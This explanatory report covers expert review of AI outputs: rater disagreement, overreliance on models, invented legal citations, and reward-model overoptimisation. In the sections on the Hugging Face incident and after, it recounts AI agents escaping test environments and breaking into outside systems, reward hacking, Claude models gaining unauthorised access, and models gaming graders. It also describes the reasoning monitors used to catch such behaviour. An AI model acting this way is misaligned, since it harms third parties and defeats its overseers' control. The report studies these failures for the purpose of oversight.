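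Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from different clinical philosophies, so averaging the ratings or adding raters can't resolve it. That seems right for some of the qualities, but the developer can resolve the dispute over boundaries by deciding whether its chatbot must say that it is an AI. The psychiatrists would then hardly disagree about whether an answer says so.

### Agreement depends on the question

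Clinicians agreed much more closely in another study in the same field. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who might be suicidal, without knowing which chatbot it was. The rating form divided the judgement into 30 concrete items, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts. The clinicians' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77.

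The two studies used different answers, raters and questions, so the form may not explain the whole difference. All of the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and may have shared its habits. When they disagreed, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst. The scoring rule may explain this, because a single serious fault gives the chatbot the worst rating on that aspect of safety, and a clinician who overlooks the fault can easily give it the best rating.

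*What Users Cannot See* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because the same two experts judged the same kind of emotional-support answers on three qualities. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how far an answer soothes the user, 0.69 on how far it reframes the problem, and only 0.40 on a quality labelled "Endorse". The margin of error for that last figure reached almost to zero.

| Reviewers | What they judged | Agreement |
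|---|---|---|
| Three psychiatrists | Boundaries of an AI system | α = −0.20 |
| Three psychiatrists | All eight qualities pooled | α = 0.15 |
| Two emotional-support experts | "Endorse" | κ = 0.40 |
| Clinicians, three per conversation | Response to suicide risk, on a 30-item form | α = 0.77 |
| Two emotional-support experts | Soothing | κ = 0.80 |

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of solutions with errors marked by experts, has comparable figures for law and surgery. For one part of it, experts checked arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sentence by sentence. Two doctors disagreed on 479 of 2,383 sentences about surgery, so they agreed on 80%, the same rate as in the worked example above. But they flagged problems much more often than the doctors in that example, which lowers the agreement expected by chance to about 54%. If both flagged equally many sentences,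 kappa is roughly 0.56.

Three American lawyers checked 268 sentences about contract law, and three others checked 254 about evidence law. In 103 of these 522 sentences, only one of the three lawyers saw a problem. If a developer had hired just one lawyer, whether each of those 103 sentences was recorded as an error would have depended on which lawyer they hired.

### Half an hour per question

The medical part of *FindTheFlaws* shows that long answers are hard to check even with plenty of time. Recchia and colleagues chose 319 exam questions, most of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and gave clinicians its full explanations. The clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. Individual clinicians matched the official key on only 51% to 59% of their questions. On 97 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. Some of these mismatches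 may reflect errors in the key, or national differences in practice, since the exam was American and most of the clinicians were British.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in an updated *FindTheFlaws*, compared experts with models from 2025. The score below runs from 0 to 1. It is high when a reviewer accepts the correct items and rejects the flawed ones:

| What to check | Experts | Best model |
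|---|---|---|
| Whether a program solves its task | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Single sentences about surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Single sentences about Lojban, an artificial language | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Whole answers to hard medical questions | 0.55 | 0.94 |

Programmers are nearly perfect judges, as the theory would suggest, because they can test their verdict by running the code. The contrast between the two medical rows is more surprising, but the two tests were run differently. Three clinicians voted on the surgery sentences, and the test left out sentences on which the original reviewers had split. A single clinician judged the whole answers. The exam questions are also public, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Still, the last row suggests that a developer can't assume one doctor working alone will catch a strong model's mistakes on difficult cases.

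It is also easier to notice that something is wrong than to identify the error. For the complete medical answers, the clinician named the same error as the reference in 34% of flawed cases, and the best model did so in 80%. Errors were hardest to identify in explanations that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. Programmers' descriptions of the flaw matched the reference in 26% of these cases, and the best model's matched in 40%. Some of the mismatches may be real flaws that the reference didn't mention.

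### When people make good drafts worse

A reviewer who misses errors wastes time and leaves the draft as it was. A reviewer may also damage a good draft, and a large trial at Yale University is the best-known evidence for this. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and gave them tasks from their own professions. Each worked either alone or with one of 13 language models. Experienced colleagues graded the results from 0 to 7. For writing and analysis tasks, which the models could also do without a person, the averages were:

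| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with a weaker model | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5.0 to 6.0 |
| People with one of the strongest models | about 4.3 |

People improved on the weaker models' output, but with the strongest models they handed in work well below what the model produced alone. Merali concludes that participants made good drafts worse by pulling them back towards their own level.

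The trial doesn't show this directly. Participants had to complete a task with a chatbot's help, not review a finished draft. Some may have pasted in only part of the task, or asked for advice and done the writing themselves. Most came from an online research platform, where they had reported their own salaries and experience. The result is good evidence that a person working with a strong model can do worse than the model alone, but it doesn't show how much of the loss came from bad editing.

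Merali's previous trial also had the opposite result, with better models leading to better work. Merali (2024), in a paper also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave 300 professional translators the same kind of choice of models. Their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. Translators may be able to recognise a good draft because they can check each sentence against the original text.

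### When people follow a bad suggestion

The opposite mistake is to trust the model too much. This can happen through anchoring, where a first number or answer pulls later judgements towards it, even if it is arbitrary. Kahneman and Klein give the example of asking one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and asking another group the same about $30,000. When both groups then estimate the price, their answers can differ by about $35,000, because the high figure makes people think of Mercedes and the low one of Volkswagen. People affected by anchoring confidently deny that the first figure influenced them.

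Automation bias is a related problem, in which people become more passive and less watchful when a machine is in charge. Tallam describes a controlled study in which crowdworkers labelled texts with or without a model's suggestion. The suggestion didn't make them any faster, but it made them more confident and drew their labels towards the model's. The model then scored higher when the researchers tested it against those labels. A developer who tests a model against "human-approved" answers collected this way is partly comparing the model with itself.

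One of the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* may have made the same mistake as the crowdworkers and trusted the model too much. GPT-4 was right on only a fifth of the questions, but he agreed with it on 69% of the first 149. Recchia and colleagues then told the clinicians how badly the model had done. On the remaining questions, his agreement with the model fell to 58%, and his agreement with the official key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians' results didn't change. Since the questions before and after the warning were different, this is suggestive at most.

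### What better procedure can fix

Defenders of expert review can reply that most of these reviewers worked under poor conditions, and the best evidence for this comes from narrower questions. The two experts on emotional support agreed well about soothing but badly about endorsing, so their training can't explain the difference. Bentley and colleagues' concrete form also supports the reply.

A reviewer can also commit to a judgement before seeing anyone else's. In the programming part of *FindTheFlaws*, two programmers judged each solution independently, and to call it wrong they had to supply a test that it failed. They then read a model's arguments for and against the solution. In 32 of about 650 cases, the two disagreed with each other or with the original label, and a university lecturer in computer science decided. The programmers' strong results are consistent with this procedure being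 useful, but no comparison group saw the arguments first, and the results may also reflect the kind learning environment that programmers work in.

Joint practice has a weaker record. The psychiatrists still disagreed widely after ninety minutes of it. Bentley and colleagues trained their clinicians and gave them feedback after every 30 conversations, but agreement did not improve. Alpha was 0.81 after the first batch and 0.77 over all three. The feedback may have kept the clinicians from disagreeing more over time, but the study couldn't test this.

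Klein's premortem technique relies on the fact that people find more faults when they believe failure is certain. A team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. A reviewer could likewise assume that a model's answer has harmed the patient and look for the cause. Nobody seems to have tested this on model outputs, and it might lead reviewers to object to answers that are fine.

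Adjudication, in which a third expert decides when two disagree, works if one of them has made a slip. It doesn't help much with a disagreement like the one over boundaries, where the third person only adds another opinion. Tallam suggests finding out first why reviewers disagree:

- If a reviewer overlooked something, correct the label.
- If the rubric left out a requirement, add it and check the earlier answers again.
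- If the question lacked necessary information, the right answer is to ask for it.
- If reviewers weigh two goals differently, such as a quick refund against further troubleshooting, the organisation has to decide.

Few researchers report enough for readers to tell these cases apart. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long texts. More than half didn't report how well their human reviewers agreed, and fewer than a third described how disagreements were resolved.

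### When the model is better than the reviewer

Even a careful procedure can't give reviewers knowledge they lack. Suppose that a model is right with probability a, that the reviewer repairs a share f of its wrong answers, and that she spoils a share s of its right ones. Then

accuracy after review = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × f

A reviewer who corrects half of a model's errors but wrongly changes 5% of its right answers would raise accuracy from 60% to 77%, but would lower it from 95% to about 93%, because the more accurate model has few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful about what they change as models improve. Accuracy has to be considered separately for each kind of task, since a model that is excellent at diagnosis overall may still do badly on rare diseases.

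Assisted critique tries to keep human reviewers useful by having a model point out possible faults for them to check, in the hope that confirming a fault is easier than finding one. Recchia and colleagues summarise the main results. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people who read a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people without them. In the same year, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a model answered test questions better than the model alone or people without it.

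In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or weaker model decides between them. This should work if false claims are harder to defend than to refute. In several experiments, judges who heard a debate were more accurate than judges who heard a single model argue for an answer that might be right or wrong. Stronger debaters also led to more accurate verdicts. Many of these experiments used short stories that only the debaters could read, which created an artificial information gap that they could close by quoting the text. Quoting a source may not help a doctor who doesn't understand a model's reasoning about a rare disease.

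Kirchner and colleagues tried to make a model's answers easier to check. They trained one model to write correct solutions and another to write convincing false ones, while a smaller model learned to tell the two apart. The solutions became easier to follow and accuracy fell modestly, but the problems were all grade-school mathematics.

These experiments mostly measured whether the judge reached the right verdict, but the reason for the verdict also matters when correcting a model. In *FindTheFlaws*, programmers found problems in half of the arguments GPT-4 gave for correct verdicts on programs. A reviewer who trusts a flawed argument may rightly reject a faulty program but tell the developer to fix a line that was fine.

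## Do failures after deployment come back as corrections, and how soon?

Errors that reviewers miss go into use, and people lose money, time or careers because of them. These losses lead to a correction only if someone notices the error, realises that a model caused it and tells the developer, and the developer then changes the model. If each of these four steps happens half the time, only one harmful error in sixteen leads to a correction.

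Even if pressure from a failure doesn't reach the developer, it can change things such as users' habits or a profession's rules. Invented legal citations are a good case for tracing this pressure, because courts publish their decisions and several people count the incidents.

### Three years of invented cases

Citations to court cases all follow the same format, so a language model can easily produce one for a case that doesn't exist. In 2023, two New York lawyers representing the plaintiff in *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls hoping at the time that the publicity would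 "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, and calls that hope naive.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of such decisions from around the world. It covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system invented, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It doesn't include invented citations that nobody caught or that a judge ignored. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

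Most US entries in the database involve people representing themselves. In October, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 of these and 587 entries involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by 12 October.

### Who pays, and who finds out

Vaquill found a median payment of only $3,000 among the US lawyer entries that record a sum, but the consequences for some lawyers are much more serious. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined the lawyers in one case $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* reports that a federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience resigned in March over a brief with fabricated quotations.

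When a lawyer cites invented cases, the client may lose more than the lawyer. In a New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in the defence's brief did not exist. The defence lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He kept citing invented cases after the judge warned him, and in February 2026 she ended the case by ruling against his client. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that in October she ordered the lawyer himself to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

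Detection depends on the opposing lawyers and the judge. The ABA Journal reports that a Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, and said courts should not be the last line of defence. Judges can miss errors too. In October 2026 a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose order cited a nonexistent decision and statements from people who did not exist. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) explains that one of the judge's law clerks had used an AI tool.

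People who find a fake case can usually guess that an AI system wrote it, but not which one. Of the 587 US lawyer entries, 321 list the tool only as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". Only 117, about a fifth, name a tool, and developers can rarely learn from those entries which version the lawyer used or what the lawyer typed.

When a court penalizes a lawyer for a model's errors, it sends the order to the lawyer, not to the company that made the model. In one Louisiana case, a law clerk spotted fabricated quotes in a first draft that Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven quotes that were false or misrepresented. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that he was fined $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course. His request to Claude was probably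 the only notice of the error that Anthropic's systems received, and it came before the judge had established what was wrong.

### Have the penalties worked?

Charlotin's figures, as Robert reports them, fell during 2026:

| Period | Cases |
|---|---|
| January to March | 462 |
| April to June | 435 |
| July to September | 376 |
| October to late November | 117 |

The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, but only 117 cases date from October or later, so at least 33 of the additions were older. Courts also take time to rule. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports a Delaware decision of November 2026 about a brief from the year before. Some of the 2026 cases therefore reflect how lawyers used the models available in 2025.

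Other countries show no such fall. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 8 Canadian decisions on misuse of AI in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 from January to late September 2026. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee counts both suspected and confirmed cases. His *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) reports 76 as of 3 September, and his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports 100 eight weeks later.

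If the American decline is real, penalties may not be the reason. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) examines sanctions under Rule 11, which lets US federal judges punish lawyers for misstating law or fact. Rodriguez concludes that the sanctions are inconsistent and have failed to deter lawyers. The individual fines he found ranged from $250 to $7,500.

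Such fines might not deter people. Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes $600 worth of work, and a lawyer who skips it runs a 2% risk of a $3,000 fine. The expected fine is $60, a tenth of the cost of checking. Damage to the lawyer's reputation and the client's case should count for more, but a lawyer in a hurry may not think of it. People who represent themselves may go to court only once and never hear about earlier fines. They account for 83% of the Canadian decisions. In 77% of the Canadian proceedings, the outcome was a warning or no recorded sanction.

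The argument that the penalties work is that lawyers now use AI much more, so if the number of cases of invented citations has stayed level, the share of AI-assisted briefs containing them has fallen. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could help separate the two explanations. Better models should help both groups, while fines and suspensions should mainly affect lawyers. Anyone could make this comparison because the database records who filed each document, but lawyers also have access to better tools, which could skew the results.

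Better models could also make errors harder to catch. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis that classed 53% of 3,609 errors as citations to nonexistent cases and 26% as misdescriptions of real ones. A clerk can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but she has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument.

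### Repairs that leave the model alone

Most of the changes traceable to the court cases are in how people work. A Philadelphia judge ordered one lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with other lawyers as a lesson, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). At least one US state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* notes. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools that check citations against real court records, and Charlotin has built his own checker. These measures can stop an invented case from reaching a judge, but they don't make the model less likely to invent one.

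A developer can also respond with a warning that leaves the checking to the user. ChatGPT, for example, displays a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

Some of the pressure has reached companies that sell AI tools to lawyers. Four months after the *Mata* decision, LexisNexis launched an AI product and advertised its linked citations as "hallucination-free". Such tools search a collection of real legal documents and give the results to the model. This is only a partial repair, made to the product around the model. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found that legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

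Makers of general chatbots already have a reason to reduce invented facts, because customers of every kind dislike them. They may also have read about the court cases, but it is hard to find evidence that fining a lawyer led to a particular change in a model. The fines are too small to matter to these companies. According to Legal Reader, all recorded US monetary sanctions for AI errors total over $1.15 million, roughly what Mercor pays its experts in a day.

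Willison (2026) quotes an argument that the law should treat an AI system as an agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company can't excuse an error by blaming the software. Courts already hold lawyers to this standard, and the lawyers bear the cost themselves. The cost of company liability would reach model developers mainly when they deploy their own models, or when customers can pass it on through contracts or by buying from someone else.

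### When the developer pays

In July 2026, OpenAI's models caused serious trouble while OpenAI itself was using them. During internal security tests, AI agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
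| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | After an outage, security staff open an incident and begin repairs; the leaders of the response don't know how much the agents are communicating |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
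| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents within a day of its own alert, because it could examine what they had been doing. A court faced with a fake citation can't examine the model's activity in this way.

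Even inside one company, though, about eight weeks passed between the first warning signs and an adequate response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. The company already had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

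OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to reward hacking, in which the agents looked for ready-made answers to their test tasks. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898) that none of the company's models had ever solved.

OpenAI responded with changes to training as well as security. It quarantined the weights of the main model involved and delayed its largest training runs. It is expanding its use of graders that look at how a model did a task and reward it for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. New training tasks teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. OpenAI now also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause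 the work.

When OpenAI also tested the models with the system prompt and surrounding software that its customers get, their tendency to attack the test infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This is good evidence that the product was repaired, although OpenAI ran the test itself. The company describes the new training as under way and gives no results for it.

### One company's failure as another's warning

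OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. Nine days later, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside organisation's test environment had an internet connection that should have been closed, and the models had been told they had no internet access.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused security tests by outside partners and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and scoring rules used to train a model) for several weeks. Outside testers must now tell the model exactly what it may and may not touch, and should confirm beforehand that the task can be solved.

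Anthropic made some of its most useful corrections before the incidents, when the only sign of trouble was odd behaviour in training. In February 2026 a model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and continued from an earlier copy. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Automated monitors had flagged some faulty environments earlier, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

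To test its theory that faulty environments contribute to such incidents, Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating in training can produce this kind of behaviour. It doesn't prove that cheating in training caused the summer's incidents, and Anthropic says only that it suspects a partial link.

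Both companies wrote these accounts about themselves. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, independently investigated the models' behaviour in the OpenAI incident, and Anthropic says it plans to work with METR on a review of its own.

### What delay costs

A fault keeps harming users until the developer repairs it. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers a day and 0.5% of them, or 500, are wrong. Users will receive 1,000 wrong answers if the repair takes two days and 45,000 if it takes ninety. A model with half the error rate would still give 22,500 wrong answers in ninety days, so a more accurate model can do more harm than a less accurate one if its developer is slower to repair it.

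The delay depends partly on how often users report errors. If a model gives 500 wrong answers a day and users report one in a thousand, the developer gets a report every two days. If it takes ten reports for anyone to recognise a pattern, users will have received 10,000 wrong answers over twenty days by then.

The cause also becomes harder to identify with delay, because people forget what they typed, companies delete logs, and the product keeps changing. If a developer makes one change a week, a fault that appears within two days has one obvious possible cause, but one that appears after ninety days has about thirteen. Two changes can also cause a fault together, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o, and thirteen changes make 78 possible pairs.

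By the time the feedback arrives, the developer may have replaced the model. The New York lawyer filed his first false citations in June 2025, and the court ordered him to pay fees sixteen months later. Cursor can retrain its model every five hours, so it could produce more than 400 versions in ninety days. Old errors are poor training material but still useful as tests, because a developer can give every new version the same question and check whether the fault has returned.

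### What a quick repair can miss

Late feedback also has the advantage that more of the result is visible, as it was to the shoppers who rated advice after seeing what they had bought. A court brief that cites an invented case may look excellent on the day the lawyer files it. Weeks later, the other side has checked the citations and the judge has read both arguments, and may find that the lawyer was right about the law despite the invented case. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who cite fake cases still win.

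OpenAI's first repair in July shows the danger of acting on partial information. On 5 July, staff could see only an outage. They blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system, then resumed the tests. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The repair dealt with one means of access, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for others. Seven weeks after the repair, OpenAI published a fuller diagnosis, which included the role of reward hacking and unsolvable tasks.

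A developer can sometimes prevent more errors by investigating a failure before trying to fix it. Suppose a fault causes 500 errors a day, and a wrong repair leaves it in place for another 90 days, which adds 45,000 errors. If she acts today on a guess that has a 50% chance of being right, she can expect 22,500 errors on average. If she investigates for ten days first and is then right 90% of the time, she can expect 9,500, with 5,000 during the investigation and 4,500 afterwards.

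She can often do better by containing the fault before she tries to repair it. If she goes back to an earlier version while she investigates, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, she avoids most of the 5,000 errors, provided the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. Pausing a test or a training run has the same effect. She can then wait to change the weights until she knows the cause.

### What the law requires developers to report

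Governments have begun to set deadlines for reporting serious failures. The main rules in the European Union, California and New York differ in what they ask for besides a report:

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Must it fix the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | It must report possible corrective measures |
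| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine | 15 days at most after learning of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, it must investigate and take corrective action |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The law prescribes no particular repair |
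| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents with frontier models | 72 hours | The law prescribes no particular repair |

Article 73 comes closest to requiring a correction, but it will bind developers only once the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply. Even then, a company might take corrective action without changing the model's weights, for example by revising the instructions for use or withdrawing the product.

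California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers, for example, a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies, but an invented citation almost certainly doesn't, even if many courts complain about it.

The deadlines also depend on what the developer has recognised. OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in two days after its alert, sooner than any of the fixed deadlines for ordinary incidents required. But eight weeks had passed before that because the people who saw the first signs and the people responsible for acting on them had different information. A 72-hour deadline does little to shorten that kind of delay if it starts only when someone decides that an incident has happened.

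## What happens when a few expert judgements must cover many outputs?

A developer can have experts review a model's work to try to catch errors before a court or a customer finds them, but experts can read only a small part of it. If a model gives 100,000 answers a day and a physician checks 300, the developer has to judge the other 99,700 from that sample.

### What 300 clean checks can prove

Even if all 300 answers are right, the model may be wrong about 1% of the time. With an error rate of p, the chance that n answers picked at random contain no error is (1 − p)^n. The usual bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

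(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 300 answers the bound is 1%, which still allows 1,000 wrong answers a day.

Such a check can easily miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 answers, there is about a 74% chance (0.999^300) that 300 random answers won't contain it. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the physician would have to check about 3,000 answers, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. These figures assume that she recognises every error. If she notices only half of them, 300 clean checks rule out only error rates above about 2%, and she misses the rare fault 86% of the time.

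Showing that a change reduced a rare failure takes far more cases. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a trial covering nearly 10,000 patient visits in Kenya, in which GPT-4o checked the notes of half the clinicians and warned them of possible mistakes. Six physicians graded the notes and found better diagnoses and treatment plans among clinicians who had the tool. Treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms, were 23% less common with the tool, but they were so rare that the difference could be due to chance. One of the researchers estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

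Targeted sampling directs the expert to answers that are more likely to be wrong, such as those that contain a dose, drew a complaint or made two automatic graders disagree. Suppose a day's 100,000 answers contain 100 faults, and a filter selects 2,000 answers that include 60 of the faults. An expert who checks 300 answers chosen at random from the whole day will probably find no faults, but she can expect to find nine if she chooses the 300 from the filtered group, which may be enough to start diagnosing the cause.

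Those nine faults alone don't show how common faults are overall, because the filter picked answers that were likely to be bad. The other 40 faults are in answers the filter let through, and they may be of a kind that nobody thought to look for. It therefore makes sense to have the expert also review a random sample of those answers. With random samples from both groups, the developer can weight the results by group size and estimate the overall error rate.

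### When code arrives faster than people can review it

Software companies already have too few reviewers, because AI tools write code faster than colleagues can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured as merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it.

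The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Across the company the volume rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that received each kind of review changed as follows:

| Kind of review | At first | By the end |
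|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Since the total had tripled, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed must have risen roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment, which gave the people who wrote those changes nothing to learn from.

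Quality did not suddenly fall afterwards. Engineers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature. Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, but He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, and that the share of changes merged means little once review has become lenient. The evidence also comes from one company with unlimited AI budgets, where developers chose when to start using the tools.

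### A grader that imitates the expert

When there are too few experts to score every output in training, developers usually use a grader that imitates them, either a reward model or a language model with a rubric. But training favours outputs that score well, including those the grader overrates. The more strongly a model is optimised against the grader, the more overrated outputs it produces. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

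Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this effect carefully in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large reward model stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which smaller reward models learned to imitate it. A language model then wrote n answers to each question, the imitator picked the one it scored highest, and the large model supplied that answer's real score. As n grew, the real score followed this curve:

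R(d) = d(a − bd)

R is the gain in real reward over the original model. The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for the best of n answers is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant a describes how fast the real reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly the imitator's errors then reduce it.

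With illustrative constants of a = 1 and b = 0.1, the real reward is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 at d = 5. At d = 10 it is back to zero, so the selection has achieved nothing, although the imitator's score has kept rising. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives a d of about 3.2.

Larger imitators and more comparisons raised the real reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the imitators did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimisation in methods that leave out the reward model and train directly on comparisons, and the curve for reinforcement learning fitted this over-optimisation well.

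Simple random errors in the grader can't explain why the real reward falls. If such errors vary as much as real quality does, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better, but a higher score still means a better answer. Systematic errors are more dangerous. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a model grader's score as a sum:

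score = real quality + bias + noise

The grader may be biased toward answers that are long, flatter the user or contain assurances of their own quality. A developer can reduce the noise by averaging several grades for each answer, but the bias remains, and training can keep raising scores by making answers longer or more flattering.

More expert judgements make a better imitator, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a law for how the greatest possible gain depends on M, the number of comparisons, and K, the divergence that the developer allows (the square of d):

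greatest gain ∝ √(min(log M, K))

The law closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the greatest gain by only about 41%, because the gain grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and log M only doubles. It also suggests that training should stop before K grows well beyond log M, since further training then risks over-optimisation.

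Aouad and colleagues assume that someone chose which answers to compare before knowing anything about their quality. The law therefore may not hold when a developer repeatedly asks the expert to compare answers that training has just produced.

### Rubrics under pressure

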